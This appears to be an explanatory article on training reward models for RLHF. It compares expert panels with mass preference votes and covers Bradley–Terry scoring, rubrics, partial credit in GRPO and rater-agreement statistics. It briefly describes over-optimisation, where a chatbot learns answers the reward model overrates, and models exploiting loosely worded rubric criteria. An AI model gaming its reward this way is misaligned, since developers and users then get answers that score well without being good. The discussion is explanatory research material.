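# Training reward models on expert judgement or on mass preference votes

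## What a reward model is and whose judgements it learns

A reward model is a program that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number scoring how good the answer is. Companies that build AI chatbots train reward models on human judgements, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces RLHF to economics, philosophy and the engineering field of optimal control. Most people first encountered its results in ChatGPT. RLHF is now one of several stages in a chatbot's training, and it matters most for qualities that are hard to check by machine, such as tone and clarity.

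The judges see only a small fraction of the answers that the reward model will later score. The model scores the rest by extrapolating from the judges' choices, so the judges set much of the standard, including parts of it that they could not have put into words. Developers can collect judgements from a few people trained in the subject or from many people without that training, and the two groups do not always pick the same answers.

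### From a comparison to a score

OpenAI set the usual pattern in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, describes it in three stages. Developers start with a language model that only continues the text it is given, and they fine-tune it on good example answers until it responds to questions. They then collect human judgements and fit a reward model to them. In the last stage, the chatbot answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

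A judgement is usually a comparison between two answers. In *Lecture 2* of a course that accompanies the book, Lambert uses the example of a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering and says that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other says that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". The judge marks the first answer as better, and the prompt, both answers and the mark together make a preference pair. Comparisons are popular because people can tell a good answer from a bad one even when they couldn't write the good one themselves. However, the mark is only relative. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that both answers may be wrong, in which case the one marked better is only less wrong than the other.

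To turn a pile of such marks into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives every item a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If the strength is the exponential of a score r, which may be any number at all, the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

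Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same probabilities as scores of −10 and −11. A score of 5 is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

The reward model is normally a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number at the end of the answer. For each preference pair, the program scores both answers and computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the judge's choice. If the model scores the judge's choice 2 points above the other answer, the loss is 0.13 and the training step changes little. If it scores the choice 2 points below, the loss is 2.13 and the step moves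 the two scores strongly towards the judge's order. Developers usually run through the data only once, because a second pass tends to make the model memorise the pairs.

Suppose 100 people compare two answers and 73 choose A. The best-fitting gap between the two rewards is about 1. The gap would be the same if all 100 people leaned slightly towards A and each chose it 73% of the time, or if the 27 people who chose B were the only cardiologists in the group.

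The formula has other limits. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it cannot express a tie, it assumes that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and it reduces every quality of an answer to one number. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, discusses the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern (1947) that is supposed to justify the single number. The theorem holds for people whose preferences are complete and consistent, but real judges change their minds during a labelling job, respond to how the interface frames the choice, and sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. So the score is an approximation that has worked well enough for the field to keep it, not a measurement of something that already exists in people's heads.

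The simplest way to use the scores is to have the chatbot write ten or thirty answers to a prompt and keep the one that scores highest. Fine-tuning the chatbot on these top-scoring answers is called rejection sampling. Full reinforcement learning instead adjusts the chatbot to maximise the average score minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Developers include the penalty because the score is only a proxy for quality. Optimising too hard for the score leads to over-optimisation, where the chatbot produces answers that the reward model overrates, and the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls.

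(Some writers say "value model" for a reward model. The value function of reinforcement learning is something else, an estimate of how much reward is still to come from a point partway through an answer.)

### Who the judges are

Most of the judges for the early systems were paid generalists. OpenAI used about forty contractors for InstructGPT, according to kube-dojo's online tutorial *RLHF & Alignment*. OpenAI gave them pages of written guidance on how to rank answers as helpful, truthful and harmless. Human evaluators preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to the raw GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size, according to the same tutorial. In Anthropic's early work, labellers talked with the model and chose between two replies on an eight-point scale, which the company reduced to a win or loss for training. Meta gathered data for Llama 2 (2023) in 14 rounds, for a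 total of over a million preference pairs, according to the blog post *The Economics of Alignment*.

User votes became available once chatbots became popular. ChatGPT has sometimes shown people two answers side by side and asked which they prefer. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public site where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models and can declare a tie. Many chatbots offer thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Some companies train models on these votes, while others use them only to see which of two models people prefer.

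The sources of these judgements range from expert panels to vote pools. An expert panel is a small group, such as a dozen hospital pharmacists, that a developer chooses for their training or experience in the field and usually pays and instructs. A vote pool is a large collection of preferences from users or general annotators, which the developer uses in aggregate.

Expert judgements cost much more to collect than mass preference votes. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, puts the cost of one human preference label at a dollar or more as of 2026, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, compared with less than a cent for a label from another AI model. A small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 over about six weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard a good part of the early batches. At one to ten dollars per label, that sum buys at most 50,000 to 500,000 labels.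 Specialists cost more than generalists, so a panel of experts can supply relatively few. A vote from someone already using the product costs the developer almost nothing, and a popular product can collect far more votes than any panel could.

Instructions matter as much as price. A paid judge works from a document that sets out priorities and corner cases, and a panel can also write a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. A user just sees two answers and clicks a button to choose one. Instructions make labels more consistent, but they also mean that the paid judge is partly applying the company's standards, so the model learns those along with the judge's own. Lambert considers it an open question whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values, and whether labels made at work carry over to the people who use the product.

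The pharmacist knows whether two drugs interact, and most voters do not. Adding voters averages out careless clicks but does not correct a mistake that most of them share. Voters do, however, know what they wanted from their question, which the pharmacist has to guess. Demand for specialist judges seems to be growing in areas where ordinary labellers don't know enough. Lambert names healthcare and law as areas where developers still need human data, while AI models now write much of the rest.

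### Three meanings of "calibration"

The word turns up in this field in at least three senses, and they have little to do with one another.

Rater calibration is training judges to use a scale in the same way. For example, two doctors might grade answers from 1 to 5, with one giving a 3 to any answer that lacks a dosage warning and the other giving it a 4. To calibrate, they review some examples together and agree on how many points to deduct for a missing warning. Under a typical vendor contract, raters spend part of the first weeks settling such differences.

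Score calibration is the match between the win probabilities a fitted reward model predicts and how often answers actually win. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. For a reward model, when two answers' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer should win about 73% of the time. If it wins only 60% of the time, the model is overconfident. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, checked a version of this on RewardBench 2, a test in which a reward model has to pick the best of four answers. Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. The link was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following exact instructions, perhaps because one small slip there ruins an answer that otherwise looks fine. Even a well-calibrated model gives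 probabilities only for comparisons. Reading a single score as the chance that an answer is correct requires a separate conversion step, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). Calibration is also always measured against particular people's choices, so a model that predicts users' votes perfectly could still be far off about doctors' votes.

Calibration to a target means adjusting a model or estimate built on plentiful data until it fits a small set of trusted judgements, called the target set. For example, a hospital might take a reward model trained on a million user votes and adjust it to agree with 300 comparisons by its own doctors. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) did something similar, but its target was a benchmark rather than the judgements of an expert panel. It started with a reward model that had picked up superficial cues from a public preference dataset.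 The researchers estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would change the model's errors on the parts of the benchmark, used those estimates to choose a weight for every pair, and retrained the model.

### Is it true, is it well made, is it right to say

A preference pair records which answer the judge preferred, but not the reason. The judge may have been considering whether an answer was true (a question of fact), well made (a question of skill), or right to say at all (a question of value). One answer can raise all three questions, as an invented medical case shows.

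A woman writes to a chatbot that her 82-year-old mother takes a blood thinner for an irregular heartbeat, has fallen twice this month, and now wants to stop the pills. The chatbot replies that the drug lowers the risk of a stroke, and that for most people who fall now and then, this benefit outweighs the added risk of bleeding. It says the daughter should try to talk her mother out of stopping. In its last line, it adds that a blow to the head while on this drug needs urgent care.

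The case for experts is strongest on questions of fact, such as whether the drug prevents strokes and how many bleeds it causes. A cardiologist knows the trials, and votes from ten thousand users who have never read one add very little. But the cardiologist's judgement is a substitute for the evidence, and where a program can check an answer directly, as in much of mathematics, developers don't need experts or voters.

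Experts and users are each better at judging some aspects of a response's skill. A doctor would see at once that the line about head injuries belongs at the top, since the mother has just fallen twice. But the worried daughter can say better than the doctor whether the explanation was clear to her.

Doctors have some standing to judge the advice to talk the mother out of it, because they have seen what strokes and bleeds do to people and their profession has norms about consent. It is much less obvious that years in cardiology qualify anyone to decide how much fear of bleeding an old woman should put up with for a lower risk of stroke, or whether a chatbot should recruit her daughter to persuade her. Another patient with the same heart condition and the same facts might reasonably choose differently. Giving experts the final say here therefore requires an argument that doesn't rest on their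 medical knowledge alone.

The three headings also overlap. "The benefit outweighs the danger" depends on a view of how bad a stroke is compared with a bleed, even though it sounds like a finding and a doctor would probably mark it as correct.

The label doesn't record the judge's reasons. If a doctor rejects the answer because the warning comes last and a user rejects it because it is bossy, both produce the same label. A reward model fitted to doctors' choices therefore learns both their pharmacology and their attitude to reluctant patients, while one fitted to users' choices learns both their sensitivity to tone and their mistakes about drugs. Developers can ask judges to rate accuracy, helpfulness and safety separately and fit a separate score to each, but somebody still has to decide how much each score counts when they conflict.

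## Building a reward signal from a small expert panel

Besides choosing between two answers, experts can write a rubric, which records their reasons before grading begins, or edit a weak answer, in which case the corrected version counts as better than the original. The rest of the process is much the same for each form of judgement. Someone has to define the field, recruit the experts, write their instructions and hold a rater calibration session. The experts then make their judgements, and the developer turns these into a score and checks it on items not used to build it.

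*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that needs only about 100 expert-graded examples. The team, at the investment company Vanguard, trained a language model to rewrite users' questions into better search queries. Experts graded each example rewrite from 0 to 2, according to whether the documents it retrieved answered the question, and explained the grade. The explanations covered whether the rewrite kept the meaning, kept the names and numbers, made the question more specific, and was well formed. The team turned those four points into a weighted rubric, which a second language model applied throughout training. Training used 79,000 questions with eight rewrites of each, so the second model graded some 630,000 rewrites using a rubric based on about 100 human gradings.

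### Choosing the field and the people

A narrow field needs fewer experts, because a hundred examples can show many of the ways a search query goes wrong. But nobody should trust the resulting score on other tasks. OpenAI chose a broad field for HealthBench, its 2025 test of how well chatbots handle health conversations. The test spans 26 medical specialties, and OpenAI needed 262 physicians to build it.

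The field also has to match the one in which people will use the model. Bansal and colleagues base their argument on finance, where judging a query takes knowledge of regulations and of a company's own terms, but their experiment used Natural Questions, a public collection of general-knowledge questions. The experiment shows that the procedure can run on a small budget, but it can't show whether financial expertise improved anything.

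Recruiters usually start with credentials. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 40,476 preference pairs that Nvidia built with annotators from two vendors. Scale AI supplied annotators for general, science and programming questions, and Translated supplied them for 13 languages other than English. The science annotators needed a degree in a relevant subject, the programmers needed work experience in software engineering, and Translated's annotators had to be fluent in their language. Requirements were lower for the general questions, which made up 46% of the total. More than 6,400 people took part, but a developer hiring a dozen specialists would need the same kind of entry requirements.

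Such requirements are easy to check, and they keep out people who could not follow the question. But they are coarse, since a chemistry degree doesn't guarantee that someone can judge an answer about physics. Stricter requirements shrink the pool and raise the price. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, recruited nine professional writers through the mailing lists of leading American creative-writing programmes. They paid $100 for ranking ten sets of three short texts, or $10 per ranking. Three writers ranked each set, so each set cost $30, well above the dollar or more that Lambert gives for an ordinary human label.

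### Instructions and rater calibration

Instructions steer experts towards some qualities of an answer and away from others. Wang and colleagues told their programmers to check whether code was correct, had enough comments and followed an established style. They trained a reward model on the programmers' choices alone and ran it on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model scores a correct answer above one with a deliberate error. The model picked the correct answer 94% of the time when that answer was also longer or better formatted, but only 52% of the time, close to chance, when the wrong answer was.

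On the programming questions in that test, a reward model trained on the science annotators' choices did better than the one trained on the programmers' (68.5% against 65.5%). Wang and colleagues suspect that their instructions were the cause. The test measures only correctness, but the programmers were also told to reward presentation, and the reward model could not separate the two. The instructions were reasonable, since style matters to people who maintain software. But a developer who hires programmers for their ability to spot bugs can lose much of the benefit of that ability with a single instruction to reward presentation too.

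Experts also need instructions for writing rubrics. Before writing any criteria, the experts in Mehta, Panavas and colleagues' *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) read several model answers to a prompt and restated in their own words what the user wanted and why. The paper gives the example of a user who asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A rubric based on the literal request would reward lists of beginner's vocabulary. The extra reading takes time on every prompt, but misreading the request would distort every score the rubric produces.

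Calibrating raters takes paid hours that produce no training data. Annotators for an earlier Nvidia dataset had to take a training course and pass trial assignments before joining.

Calibration sessions can also pass on the trainer's habits. Scale AI's annotators mostly rated one answer clearly better than the other, while Translated's most often rated the two nearly equal. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, on purpose or not, to give firmer verdicts, though the multilingual questions may have been easier. If training was the cause, part of what looks like expert opinion reflects the vendor's training. A session can also pressure an expert to give up a dissenting view that was worth keeping.

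### Preference pairs from specialists

Comparing two answers is the least demanding task to give an expert. Nvidia's annotators rated each pair on a six-step scale, from one answer being much better to the other being much better, or rejected both. They gave their reason in one or two sentences. They could search the web but not use a language model. Three to five people judged each pair.

The team then threw out every pair that any annotator had rejected outright. For each remaining pair, it kept the three verdicts closest to one another, and it dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. This filter produces cleaner labels and explains part of the high agreement that Wang and colleagues report afterwards. But it also removes contested questions, and some of those may be the ones where an expert's knowledge mattered most.

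Reward models trained on these pairs scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, another test of telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Both figures were about ten points above the best earlier results. When Wang and colleagues trained the same starting model on older datasets, the best of the resulting models scored about five points lower than the new ones.

The 82.4% came from a reward model trained only on the multilingual pairs, whose annotators had qualified by fluency in a language, not by subject expertise. The model trained on the general, science and programming pairs reached 79.9%. It was also more sensitive to answer length. When the wrong answer became long while the right one stayed short, its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, whereas the multilingual model's fell from 84.7% to 78.3%. Wang and colleagues didn't give the same pairs to specialists and to ordinary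 annotators, so their results can't separate the value of expertise from that of careful filtering or better questions.

A preference pair records which response an expert preferred, but not why. Nvidia's annotators also wrote down their reasons, but a standard reward model is trained only on their preferences.

### How a rubric produces a score

A rubric records experts' reasons for judging an answer good or bad. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 physician-written criteria, about ten per conversation, according to Mehta and colleagues. Each criterion adds points for something the answer should do or subtracts points for something it should not do.

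The daughter from the last section, whose mother wants to stop taking her blood thinner, makes a convenient example. A physician might write these criteria for her question:

- +5 if the answer says that a blow to the head on this drug needs urgent care
- +3 if it suggests that a doctor look into the falls
- −4 if it urges the daughter to talk her mother out of stopping

The chatbot mentioned the head injury and urged persuasion but never suggested looking into the falls, so it earns 5 − 4 = 1 point. The maximum is 5 + 3 = 8, which makes the score 1/8, or 0.125. Without the −4 criterion, the same answer would score 5/8, or 0.625, so the physician's view about pressuring a reluctant patient lowered the score by 0.5. A preference pair could contain the same view, but here it is written as a criterion with a weight, so anyone can find it and dispute it.

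The score also depends on whether the formula subtracts points for a mistake or awards them for avoiding it. Some developers word a warning positively, so an answer earns the 4 points by not urging persuasion. The maximum then rises to 12, and the chatbot's answer scores 5/12, or about 0.42. But an empty answer scores 4/12 because it avoids the mistake, whereas it would score 0 if the formula subtracted points instead.

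An automated grader applies the rubric, since no panel could grade every answer a model writes during training. For HealthBench, the grader is GPT-4.1, which marks each criterion as met or not met. OpenAI compared its marks with those of physicians, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed the 60,896 marks from 186 physicians in that data. GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709. This measure averages the grader's success on "met" and on "not met", so a grader that marked every criterion as met would score only about 0.44, even though physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time.

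In this comparison, GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as closely as they agreed with one another, and the physicians disagreed with one another on 22.5% of cases. However, the comparison covers only 34 criteria that recur across many conversations, so it doesn't show how well GPT-4.1 grades the tens of thousands of others.

A grader can also misapply a sound rubric, and *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects cases of this. One grader noted that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, then preferred it anyway because it explained the problem better. In another case, two answers to a question about hydration both met every item, so the grader made up its own grounds for choosing between them. Rubrics in general are weak in this way, because when a criterion isn't written down, either the answer gets no credit for meeting it or the grader judges by its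 own preferences.

Mehta and colleagues try to catch misreadings by testing each criterion before they use it. The expert grades a sample answer by hand and checks that the grader agrees. The expert then edits the answer so that the correct mark changes, and checks that the grader's mark changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the grader counted "his heart" as a violation. The expert rewrote the criterion to specify repeated stressed consonants at the start of words, and the grader then graded both versions of the answer correctly. This testing is slow with dozens of criteria per prompt, but a model in training can easily exploit a loosely worded criterion.

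### Why partial credit helps training

Rubrics also give a model credit for getting partway, which matters because of how a common training method works. In group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the program compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

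Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Suppose the reward is pass or fail, and the model passes with probability p. The chance that all eight answers in a group get the same result is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. For a hard prompt with p = 0.1, 43% of groups therefore give no signal about which answers are better, nearly always because every answer failed. A rubric can still rank eight failed answers, since one that meets 28 of 30 criteria scores higher than one that meets 15.

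In the Vanguard experiment, the graded reward gave answers different scores in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for the pass-or-fail reward. The trained model also found the right documents more often, improving by up to 6% on one standard search measure and 6.7% on another. But the graded reward combined the experts' rubric with an automatic measure of search success that also gave partial credit, so some of the gain may not have depended on the experts.

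### Expert rubrics against machine-written ones

A language model can write rubrics far more cheaply than a physician can, so paying experts is worthwhile only if they add something the model doesn't. Mehta and colleagues make the strongest case that they do. All four authors work at Surge AI, which sells human-made training data to AI companies, so they have a commercial interest in the answer.

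The experts wrote prompts that imitate office work, such as scheduling meetings under many conditions or drafting business documents, each with a rubric of 10 to 40 criteria. One expert wrote each prompt and its rubric, a second reviewed them, and a senior reviewer settled disputes. The team then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 900 of these prompts, using the share of criteria met as the reward. On prompts held back from training, that share rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. A model about 60 times larger met 73.9% without this training.

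The trained model also improved on other teams' tests. Its score rose from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF, a Meta test with its own rubric authors, and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge, which tests longer conversations. The largest gain, from 23.6% to 45.7%, was in remembering instructions over several turns, although every training prompt had only one turn. Surge AI also trained a much larger model, GLM 4.6, to do customer-support work in a simulated company. After one pass through the tasks, it improved by 11.4 points on held-back tasks from the same simulation and by 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside tests of software tool use.

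Mehta and colleagues present this as evidence of data efficiency. The training set is small, at 900 prompts, but writing its rubrics took considerable expert labour. The public part of their dataset averages 21 criteria per prompt. At that rate, 900 prompts would need nearly 19,000 criteria, each drafted, reviewed and tested against the grader. The small-model result also comes from a single training run, as they acknowledge. Most importantly, they didn't train a second model on machine-written rubrics for the same prompts. Their closest comparison is with a team at Meta that used machine-written rubrics and gained 6.7 points on AdvancedIF, while Mehta and colleagues gained 8.4. The Meta team started from a different model, and Mehta and colleagues call the comparison only suggestive.

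To explain why experts should help, they cite a gap of roughly 27 points in how accurately language models judge answers with human-written and machine-written rubrics. The figure comes from *RubricBench*, by Zhang and colleagues at universities and the technology company Tencent. The researchers took 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets, including Nvidia's, and had annotators write a short rubric for each question without seeing the answers. Language models then tried to pick the answer that people had preferred. DeepSeek-v3.2 was right 57.8% of the time with rubrics it wrote itself and 84.9% with the human ones, a gap of 27.1 points. Across seven models, the gap ranged from 22 to 28 points.

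The machine-written rubrics tended to check the wrong things. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the machine-written one rewarded correct arithmetic, so the grader preferred an answer that assumed 3%. Having the models write more rubrics per question didn't help. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) reports a similar problem on HealthBench, where machine-written rubrics captured the general intent of the physicians' rubrics but missed their detailed clinical criteria.

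Zhang and colleagues selected pairs that were hard to judge, often because the worse answer was longer, tidier or more confident, so the gap on ordinary pairs is probably smaller than 27 points. They also measured how well a model judges finished answers and did not train any models, so the gap can't explain why training on Surge AI's rubrics worked.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, found that training with rubrics written for each question worked better than training with a single generic rubric. In their main experiments, language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, using a reference answer in place of an expert. In the best version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one mark from 1 to 10 instead of adding up points. On HealthBench, this beat training with a grader that had no rubric by up to 31% in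 relative terms.

They then trained models on 3,500 HealthBench questions, for which the physicians' own rubrics exist, and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader's overall mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Grader's overall mark with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
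| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Machine-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics scored 2.8 points higher than rubrics a machine wrote without a reference answer, but no higher than those it wrote with one. The test uses rubrics from the same group of physicians, which might have been expected to give theirs an advantage. Gunjal and colleagues work at Scale AI, which also sells expert annotation, so this result goes against their employer's commercial interest. The top two rows are too close for me to rank, and the paper describes them as comparable.

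The two studies fit together if experts' main contribution is knowing what a good answer contains. In *RubricBench*, models did badly when they wrote rubrics from the question alone. Given a good answer to work from, a model could write a checklist about as useful as a physician's. A developer might therefore save money by having physicians write answers and letting a model derive the criteria. However, a good answer shows what to do more clearly than what to avoid. If a physician's answer leaves the decision about the blood thinner to the mother, for example, the model might not write a criterion against pressuring her.

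### Edits from professional writers

Writing quality is hard to put into criteria, and editors often improve a sentence without being able to state the rule. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu therefore used the edits themselves as data. They started with 1,282 paragraphs written by language models and edited by professional writers, with about eight edits per paragraph. Each paragraph also had a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing, so it provides two scores and a preference pair in which the edited version is preferred. Editing takes longer than choosing between two versions, but the original and the edit share most of their content, so the difference between them shows fairly directly what the expert disliked.

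The team trained several reward models on 1,000 of these items and tested them on a benchmark of 4,729 comparisons from five datasets. The judgements in four datasets came from professionals or other experts, and those in the fifth came from visitors to Arena, the public voting site. The best reward model, a fairly small one, averaged 74.3% across the five. GPT-4o, given no examples, scored 40.9%, which is worse than guessing, largely because it chose machine-written text over human writing.

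The average conceals very different results:

| Dataset | Comparison | Best reward model | AI-text detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | human against AI | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Art or Artifice | human against AI, and AI against AI | 80.6% | 72.6% |
| LAMP-test | AI drafts and edited versions | 72.6% | 56.5% |
| Style Mimic | human against human | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| LM Arena | AI against AI, judged by voters | 51.0% | 48.4% |

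The detector is a commercial program that only estimates whether a machine wrote a text, yet it averaged 65.0%. Spotting AI prose is therefore enough to score well on much of the benchmark. The stronger evidence for the reward model is its lead on edited drafts and on pairs of human texts, where detection doesn't help. The reward model did no better than chance at predicting the voters' choices. Chakrabarty and colleagues think those votes may be noisier and reflect broader concerns than writing quality.

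Edits show only what the editor chose to fix. An editor can remove a cliché from a dull paragraph but may leave the dull idea alone, because fixing it would mean starting again. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran into this limit when they wanted to score excellent human writing, which their edited AI paragraphs didn't include. They added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, giving each a 10, and 80 by creative-writing students who had published in literary magazines, giving each a 7.5. The researchers chose these scores themselves, so the top of the scale isn't based on edits.

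### Checking the score on held-out items

The last step is to check whether the score matches expert judgement on new items. Developers may be tempted to skimp on this because it takes more expert time and they already have a working score. Bansal and colleagues compared their rubric's scores with their experts' grades before training. That can catch a badly worded rubric, but the grades came from the same sample of about 100 rewrites whose explanations had supplied the criteria. A rubric should fit the examples it was based on, so the comparison reveals little about how the rubric would score a new kind of mistake.

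Chakrabarty and colleagues ran a more demanding test with their nine writers. The researchers used language models to produce 100 first drafts and 20 edited versions of each, then used the reward model to select the best edit. The writers ranked the first draft, a randomly chosen edit and the selected edit without using the reward model's scores. The selected edit had an average rank of 1.58, the random edit 2.09 and the first draft 2.26. At $10 per ranking, the 300 rankings cost about $3,000.

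Overall, the writers agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the scores differed by more than one point. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two texts only 55% of the time when their scores were within half a point of each other, and 80% of the time when the gap exceeded three points. A developer could use these rough calibration figures to decide when to trust the score and when to pay for another expert opinion. However, the researchers removed every edit that scored below the first draft before the writers saw anything, so the test could not uncover good edits that the reward model had wrongly scored below the draft.

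## Checking whether the experts agree

A reward model that picks the same text as professional writers 66% of the time might be mediocre or close to the best possible, depending on how often two writers agree. If they often differ, the developer also needs to know why. Careless mistakes tend to cancel when more people rate each answer, but two careful experts with different standards will keep disagreeing however many answers they rate. Few developers publish how often their raters agree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most methods sections had no agreement statistics.

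### Percentage agreement, ICC and alpha

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but luck can inflate it. If two doctors each mark 90 of 100 answers as safe, each choosing the 90 at random, they will agree on about 82 answers without reading any of them. Measures such as Cohen's kappa correct for the agreement expected from luck, so these doctors would score about 0, while doctors who always agreed would score 1. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a dataset with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of only 0.59.

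When nearly all the answers are bad, two physicians can agree on almost every one and still get a low kappa, because chance alone would produce nearly as much agreement. This happened in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) with two small models whose answers the physicians mostly marked as incorrect. Percentage agreement depends on what counts as a match. The healthcare review describes an AI grader that matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

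For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = variation between answers / (variation between answers + variation between raters + leftover variation)

An ICC of 0.27 means that 27% of the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers, and the other 73% comes from differences between raters and from inconsistency in their ratings. This is the "agreement" ICC. The "consistency" ICC excludes constant differences between raters, so it doesn't fall when one doctor always scores two points lower than a colleague. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both, because a consistency figure well above the agreement figure means that some raters are consistently stricter than others.

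Krippendorff's alpha compares two kinds of disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The observed disagreement is the typical distance between two judges' scores for the same answer. The expected disagreement is the typical distance between any two scores in the whole collection. Alpha is 1 when the judges always agree and 0 when they agree no better than chance. It can also fall below 0, which *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) interprets as a sign that the judges tend to score in opposite directions.

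Alpha can also be negative when experts prefer the same answers but differ in how strictly they score. Suppose one doctor scores three answers 4, 4 and 5, and another scores them 2, 2 and 3. Their percentage agreement is zero because they never give the same score, but their consistency ICC is 1 because they rank the answers identically. Their agreement ICC is 0.14, and their alpha, with distances squared, is −0.36. Alpha is negative because the two-point gap between the doctors is larger than the usual gap between two of the six scores picked at random.

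By convention, an alpha of 0.80 or more is satisfactory, 0.67 to 0.79 supports only tentative conclusions, and anything lower is unreliable. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* describes two competing scales for the ICC. On the more lenient scale, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.59 is fair, 0.60 to 0.74 is good, and 0.75 or more is excellent. On the stricter scale, anything below 0.50 is poor and only values above 0.90 are excellent. There is no standard acceptable ICC, so whether 0.45 is fair or poor depends on which scale the researcher prefers.

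Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) warn in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that alpha does not distinguish steady bias from random scatter. The ICC falls when the answers are all about equally good, even if the raters' scores are close together, because it depends on variation between answers. None of these measures can show that the experts are right, because doctors who share an outdated belief can agree perfectly.

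### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues tested expert agreement in mental health, where no laboratory test can determine what a good answer is. They invented messages from people with problems such as psychosis, self-harm and addiction, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the person described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages. Three certified psychiatrists, chosen to differ in specialty and theoretical outlook, then scored all 360 answers from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which model wrote each one.

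Before they started, the psychiatrists attended a 90-minute rater calibration session. They went through the scales, discussed what each score meant, practised on other answers and talked over their differences. Their agreement was still poor on every factor, as these results show:

| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Alpha | Mean score: A / B / C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 | 3.82 / 3.54 / 2.13 |
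| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 | 4.33 / 3.96 / 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 | 4.32 / 3.94 / 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 | 4.28 / 3.78 / 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 | 4.19 / 3.65 / 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 | 4.42 / 3.76 / 3.69 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 | 4.20 / 3.73 / 3.51 |
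| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 | 3.94 / 3.72 / 3.54 |
| All factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 0.147 | 4.19 / 3.76 / 3.64 |

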